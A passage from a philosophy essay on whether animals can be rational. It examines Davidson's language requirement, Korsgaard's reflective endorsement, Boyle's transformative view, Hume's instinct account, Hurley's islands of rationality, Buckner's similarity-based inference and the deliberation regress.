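But if following the laws of nature is enough for rationality, hesitation does not seem to be a weakness. A man who hesitates over a menu follows the laws of physics just as the planet Jupiter or a pig does. He would then be as rational as they are, and Rorario could no longer say that animals use reason better than people. To keep that claim, Smith needs a standard that some things in nature fail to meet.

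Smith writes that animals are "in a sense incapable of being wrong" because they don't examine alternatives. If a gazelle runs the wrong way and a lion catches it, its deliberation didn't fail, because it never deliberated. Yet an animal that can do the right thing must also be able to do the wrong thing, or the word "right" adds nothing. One of Plutarch's speakers, in another dialogue, argued that dogs must have reason because they can go mad, just as only a creature with legs can be lame. Rabies shows only that a disease can disrupt whatever controls a dog's behaviour, but he was right that a capacity and its failures go together.

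Smith could reply that an animal makes a mistake when its behaviour fails to do what it evolved to do. A moth that circles a lamp would then be mistaken, and so would a pea plant that grew its roots in poor soil. Planets could not be mistaken, because they did not evolve to do anything. This definition is reasonable, but it turns reason into biological rationality, which nobody thought required deliberation. It leaves open whether the gazelle had a reason for running or was simply built to run.

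### Belief and the concept of belief

Rorario's book also became part of an older argument about reflection. In the 1690s the French philosopher Pierre Bayle used a dictionary article on Rorario to discuss the souls of animals. Des Chene recounts Bayle's example of a dog whose master has beaten it for jumping at a plate of meat. The next time, the dog sees the stick and holds back. Bayle thought the dog must have compared the present with the past and drawn a conclusion.

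Ignace Pardies, a French Jesuit, had already suggested a way to resist this by distinguishing perceiving something from knowing that one perceives it. Someone lost in thought may look at a passing friend without noticing her, and Pardies thought that animals perceive only this way. Bayle replied that anything that senses also knows that it senses. This seems too strong, since people often drive past a turning they were looking at. But even if Pardies was right about animals, he still had to show that the dog needs to know that it perceives in order to reason about the stick.

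The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered an argument for a requirement of this kind in 1982. Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asked what makes any creature rational, and declined to say whether dolphins or politicians were. His criterion was having propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that the bus will come. He argued as follows:

1. A creature is rational only if it has propositional attitudes.
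2. It can have propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
3. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
4. It can have the concept of belief only if it has language.
5. So only creatures with language are rational.

Davidson supported the third premise with an example about surprise. A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then finds it empty. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he realises that what he believed was false, so he must have some idea that beliefs can be false. Davidson thought that anyone with beliefs must be able to be surprised in this way. For the fourth premise, he argued that people get the idea of a false belief by talking with others about things they can all observe, and finding that they disagree.

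The argument is appealing partly because it is hard to say exactly what an animal believes. Davidson borrowed the example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree? *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, mentions Wittgenstein's similar thought that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. These examples show that a dog can't have every belief a person can, but not that it has none, because a belief can be about that tree without being about the tree's age.

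The third premise is the weakest. Someone who finds her pocket empty can stop believing there is a coin in it and start believing there isn't. She has changed her mind because of what she saw, without thinking about her earlier belief. Davidson could insist that this isn't surprise in his sense, but then he needs another reason to think that every believer must be capable of such surprise.

Young children make it harder to argue that rationality requires reflection. In a well-known test, children hear a story in which a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it while he is away. Most three-year-olds say that he will look in the new place. They don't seem to fully understand that he can have a false belief, yet they clearly have beliefs of their own about where the chocolate is. Babies have no language, but they reach for toys and look for ones that have dropped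 out of sight.

Davidson might reply that three-year-olds have part of the concept, since they know what it is to be wrong about something. He later conceded that we lack a good vocabulary for describing minds that are still developing the ability to think. But if a child can have part of the concept, and so be partly a thinker, an ape might be partly a thinker too.

Davidson also described the requirement as having the concept of objective truth, the idea that how things are doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. This version is easier to accept, because a belief is correct only if it is true. But it is less obvious that the concept requires language. The chimpanzees that saw grapes through lenses may have had some grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are.

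### Stepping back from an impulse

Christine Korsgaard's argument is as much about action as about belief. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she describes how people can step back from their impulses. A man who wants to eat a slice of cake can notice that desire and ask whether it is a good reason to eat the cake. Once he can ask this, he has to decide whether to act on the desire, and if he does, he treats it as a reason. On Korsgaard's view, an animal can't ask this question, so it acts on its desires without treating them as reasons.

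*Plutarch on the Question of Justice for Animals* (2009) describes an ancient version of this idea, on which animals can't step back from a desire and evaluate the different goods they could choose. Those who held this view concluded that people owe animals no justice. Korsgaard doesn't draw this conclusion, and doesn't regard animals as machines. In later work she calls what they do action, and accepts that many of them are intelligent because they learn from experience. But she distinguishes this intelligence from rationality, which she thinks is the ability to be aware of what inclines us to believe or do something and to judge whether it is a good reason.

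One motive for such a view is that it makes sense of responsibility. McAninch (2015) explains that if an action didn't properly belong to the agent, we couldn't hold her answerable for it. We expect a thief to justify himself, but not a jay that steals another jay's peanuts. This supports Korsgaard's conclusion only if having a reason is the same as being answerable for it. A two-year-old who opens a drawer to get a biscuit seems to have a reason for opening it, although we couldn't fairly hold her answerable for doing so.

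Adults also do many sensible things without reflecting. *acting rationally* (2019), a set of notes on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, gives the example of a tennis player who makes a brilliant shot. She has no time to reflect on her impulse to run to the net, and might well miss the ball if she tried. Yet we praise the shot as intelligent, which we wouldn't do if she had hit it by accident.

Korsgaard can reply that the player has the capacity to reflect. If somebody asked afterwards, the player could explain that she hit the ball short because her opponent was too far back to reach it. She could also assess that reason, even though she didn't at the time.

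Another of Arpaly's examples is harder to answer in this way. Over three years, a student called Emily takes in many good reasons to leave her graduate programme, but never includes them when she deliberates about whether to stay. At the end of the third year, she realises that she should leave. Arpaly calls this "dawning". Emily can probably explain her decision once she has made it, but she changed her mind in response to the reasons before she had stepped back to assess them. So an unreflective change of mind can be more rational than the deliberation that preceded it.

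### Added to an animal mind, or transforming it

Matthew Boyle explains the tennis player's rationality differently. He thinks the capacity to reflect changes everything else in a person's mind, including how she perceives and what she wants. In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2016) criticises the view that people have the same kind of perception and desire as other animals, plus a separate ability to monitor and regulate them. He calls such theories additive, and philosophers call his own view transformative.

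Boyle argues that the additive view has the same difficulties with reflection and the animal mind beneath it that Descartes had with mind and body. Descartes struggled to explain how an immaterial mind could affect a body, and how the two could make up one person. Suppose a woman sees rain through the window. If her perception were merely an inner event that a separate faculty inspected, she would be like someone reading a gauge. We would have to explain why the reading gave her a reason to believe it was raining, and why the seeing and the judging belonged to one mind. On Boyle's view, her seeing the rain is already the act of a creature that can take what it sees as a reason.

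This explains the tennis player well. Reflection doesn't have to interrupt her shot to make it rational, because her perception and movements are already those of a rational being. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward applies Boyle's distinction to skilled movement. He argues that much recent work on how minds depend on bodies mistakenly treats reasoning as a separate layer on top of practical skill.

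However, the evidence from perception doesn't fit the view easily. A ball in a 3D film seems to fly out of the screen even to people who know it doesn't, which suggests that at least some of human vision works independently of what people believe. Boyle could reply that he never claimed reflection controls perception, only that a person can take what she sees as a reason or refuse to. But that makes the transformation less dramatic, because much of her vision might be the same as a monkey's, even though she can do more with what she sees.

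*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, an abstract on the website of Washington University in St. Louis, makes the related objection that transformative theories confuse what perception contributes to knowledge with our ability to reflect on that contribution. It adds that if animals don't perceive in exactly the sense that people do, they don't perceive at all. Few people would now accept that animals don't perceive, since this would mean that a hawk doesn't see the mouse it catches.

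The Spanish doctor Gómez Pereira did accept something like it. As Muratori explains, he argued in 1554 that if animals had sensations, they would have to use them to tell friends from enemies. They would then be making judgements, and nothing would separate their souls from human ones. He found this absurd, so he concluded that animals feel nothing. Boyle doesn't go nearly so far, since he allows that animals perceive in their own way. But he has to explain what their perception has in common with ours, and the more the two share, the less there is for reflection to transform.

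Infants are another difficulty. A baby doesn't go from an animal's perception to a rational being's overnight, so if perception changes in kind when reflection develops, the change must be gradual, and there must be a time when the child is in between. Boyle could say that a baby is an immature member of a rational species, as a newborn kitten with its eyes closed belongs to a species that can see. That classifies the baby but doesn't describe what is happening in her mind when she reaches for a spoon.

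### Hume on reason as an instinct

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people and animals learn from experience in the same way. In *Of the reason of animals* (1739), he proposed a test for theories of the mind. If people and animals do the same sort of thing, a theory should explain it in the same way for both. He complained that philosophers' explanations of human thinking were usually too subtle to fit animals, children or even most adults.

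His main example is a dog that hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating. The dog has learned this from experience. If the beatings start to follow a different sign, the dog will come to expect them after that sign instead. We can set out the argument about such inferences like this:

1. People and animals both expect what has happened before to happen again in similar circumstances.
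2. To reach this expectation by argument, they would need to establish that nature will go on behaving as it has.
3. Animals and children have never considered such an argument, and adults don't rely on one in everyday life.
4. So the expectation comes from custom, a tendency of the mind that nature gave us.
5. A tendency of this kind is an instinct.

Hume concluded that "reason is nothing but a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls", referring to reasoning from experience, not mathematics. Nine years later, in *Of the Reason of Animals*, he wrote that animals are not guided by reasoning when they make inferences from experience. This need not be a change of mind, because he now used "reasoning" to mean a process of argument. He added that children, ordinary people and even philosophers are seldom guided by it either.

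The argument is persuasive about where our reasoning starts. A child who burns her finger and avoids the next flame hasn't proved that fires will stay hot. Modern research also supports the idea that learning depends on innate tendencies. The rats that connected sickness with taste, and shocks with lights and noises, didn't learn to make those kinds of connections.

Hume used the word "instinct" both for what teaches a man to avoid fire and for what teaches a bird to sit on her eggs. The first works by letting experience change what the man expects. The second, by Hume's own account, improves little or not at all with practice. Both could be instincts without both being reason. The tendency to learn from experience may count as reason because it uses evidence, while a fixed tendency to sit on eggs may not use evidence at all.

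A critic might also say that Hume explains why people make these inferences without showing that they are right to. Custom produces superstitions as well as good predictions. A man who wore green socks to two successful interviews may come to expect good luck from them. Hume partly answered this objection in a long note listing reasons why some people reason better than others, and why people reason better than animals. Better reasoners observe and remember more, follow longer chains of consequences, separate the circumstances that matter from those that merely accompany them, and learn from books and conversation. These differences are all matters of degree, and they leave room for reflection, because the man with the socks could ask himself whether anything else had changed between his interviews.

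### Islands of rationality

Susan Hurley thought an animal could be rational in one part of its life and not in others. *The questions of animal rationality* (2006), the introduction to a collection she edited with Matthew Nudds, explores how animals might behave rationally without reasoning as people do. Hurley herself proposed that animals may occupy "islands of practical rationality". On such an island, an animal can choose between different means to the same end, use the same means for different ends, and make mistakes.

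She discussed experiments by Sarah Boysen on a chimpanzee called Sheba. Boysen showed Sheba two dishes of sweets. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other one. To get more sweets, she had to point to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. Sheba already knew some written numerals, so Boysen replaced the sweets with cards showing numbers. Sheba then pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

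Sheba could evidently follow the rule, but only when she couldn't see the sweets. Calling her simply rational or irrational would be misleading, because she had a reason for pointing to the smaller number but couldn't act on it in front of a pile of sweets. People can have a similar difficulty when they resolve to eat less chocolate and then open a box of it.

One objection is that a real reason has to be general. Evans's generality constraint implies that someone who understands why the smaller number is the better choice should be able to apply that reason to sweets too. Hurley replied that the constraint may hold for concepts used in theoretical thought but is too demanding for practical reasons.

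People also reason well in some contexts and poorly in others. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, D, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards that could break the rule. The right choice is A and 7, because the A could have an odd number behind it and the 7 could have a vowel. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. But suppose each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people correctly turn over the card that shows beer and the one that shows 16. The two puzzles have the same logical form, yet nobody concludes that people who solve only the second have no reasons for their choice.

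This makes Hurley's view plausible, but it matters how small an island of rationality can be. A person who solves the beer puzzle can usually see why 7 was the right card once someone explains it. Sheba may have no similar way to connect her success to other problems. And if an island can be as small as one response to one situation, we could describe every reflex as an island of rationality.

### Inference without language

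In *Rational Inference* (2019), Cameron Buckner tries to describe the simplest genuine inference. He argues that an animal can make one by judging how similar a situation is to others it knows. For example, a monkey might find an unfamiliar fruit after learning that soft, sweet-smelling fruits are good to eat and hard, bitter-smelling ones aren't. The new fruit is an odd colour, but it is soft and smells sweet, so the monkey eats it. The features that make the fruit worth eating also lead the monkey to eat it, even though the monkey doesn't reason in sentences.

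For Buckner, such a choice is rational if it meets two conditions. First, the judgement has to depend on how the animal itself represents its options, so that we can explain the choice by what the animal took the fruit to be like. Second, the features it relies on have to be a good guide where it lives. If ripe fruits in the monkey's forest are usually soft and sweet-smelling, the monkey has good grounds for eating this one.

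Someone could object that the monkey has no control over these judgements and eats the fruit because it strikes the monkey as good. Buckner replies that some animals respond to how reliable their own judgements are. In an experiment Robert Hampton published in 2001, two rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could choose to take a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a better food than declining did, but a wrong answer earned nothing. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they apparently declined more often when they had forgotten the picture.

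A monkey that declines makes use of the state of its own memory, which the desert ant at its nest entrance doesn't seem to do with its home vector. This isn't full reflection, because the monkey might decline simply when nothing comes to mind, without thinking that its memory is unreliable. If Pardies thought that animals either know that they perceive or don't, he overlooked intermediate cases like this one.

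### What stops the slide to the thermostat

Anyone who thinks rationality comes in degrees has to say what has none at all. If a rat has some rationality and a wasp perhaps a little, a thermostat might seem to have a tiny amount, since it responds to the temperature and can register it wrongly if someone holds a match under it. Dretske's requirement of learning would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude all innate behaviour.

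Hurley's conditions better distinguish a rat from a thermostat. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat will keep switching it on however cold the room gets, because it has one response to one quantity and can't detect whether the response works. A rat whose lever stops producing food will eventually stop pressing, and may try something else. The rat has information about what pressing does, and a want that other actions could also satisfy. In the thermostat, the information and the want are not separate, since "too cold" and "switch on" are the same state.

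A more complex thermostat could turn on the boiler, switch to an electric heater if the room stayed cold, and record which had worked. It would meet more of the conditions for rationality. We could then call it slightly rational, or we could add the condition that a rational creature must have wants of its own, which would exclude the thermostat because the warmth matters only to the people in the house. The second answer seems right to many people, but it needs a theory of wanting, which neither Hurley's conditions nor Buckner's provide.

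The view can be correct even if the boundary it draws is vague. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, we can be sure that an ordinary thermostat doesn't respond to reasons even if we can't say exactly where responding to reasons begins. An animal that responds to an undermining defeater, as the chimpanzees may have done, would be a much stronger candidate.

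### Why deliberation has to start somewhere

There is also a general argument that some rationality must be unreflective. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder set out a version of it for actions in 2012. Suppose people can act for a reason only after deliberating about whether to do so. Deliberating is itself something people do, often for good reasons. A man choosing a kettle, for example, starts to compare prices because he doesn't want to waste money. On this supposition, he must first have deliberated about whether to compare them. But he also did that for a reason, so he must have deliberated about whether to do that, and so on without end. He could therefore never start comparing prices.

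Deliberation seems to be as much an action as going for a walk, since people decide to think something over, put it off until the morning and give up when they are tired. This makes it hard to avoid the problem by denying that deliberation is an action. If it is instead an action that people don't perform for reasons, then every rational choice would begin with something that, like a sneeze, isn't done for a reason. It would then be hard to explain why such a choice was any more rational than one made without deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people can act for reasons without deliberating first.

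Lewis Carroll described a similar problem about reasoning in 1895, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. His example comes from geometry, but a simpler one works the same way. The tortoise accepts that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday, the shop is shut. But it won't accept that the shop is shut until Achilles adds the premise that if both those statements are true, the shop is shut. The tortoise accepts this too, then asks for a further premise linking all three statements to the conclusion. It can keep asking for another premise however many Achilles adds.

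The story is usually taken to show that making an inference is different from accepting another premise. At some point, a person who believes that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday simply has to conclude that it is shut. She can check this step, but checking involves further steps, and she can't check all of those first.

McAninch reports that some philosophers have raised the same worry about requiring an agent to recognise her reasons reflectively. If recognising a reason is itself something she must do for a reason, she needs to recognise that second reason too. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks reflection must come before every rational act. It is less serious for Korsgaard if she requires only the capacity to reflect, and it isn't a problem for Boyle, who never claimed that the tennis player reflects before each shot.

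So the regress doesn't prove that a creature with no capacity for reflection can be rational, but those who deny it have to accept that a person's unreflective steps can be rational in themselves, since her reflection depends on them. If an ape takes the same kind of step, moving from an empty cup to a full one because of what it has seen, they need to explain why its inability to reflect on the step afterwards makes the step less rational.

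The regress also doesn't show that every instinct is rational. Children must learn some words without definitions, because they couldn't understand any definition until they knew some words, but it doesn't follow that every noise a child makes is a word. The steps that stop the regress depend on the reasoner's other beliefs. The woman who concludes that the shop is shut, for example, would stop believing it if she found out that it was only Saturday. The chicks that kept chasing a retreating food bowl weren't deliberating either, but they did nothing comparable.
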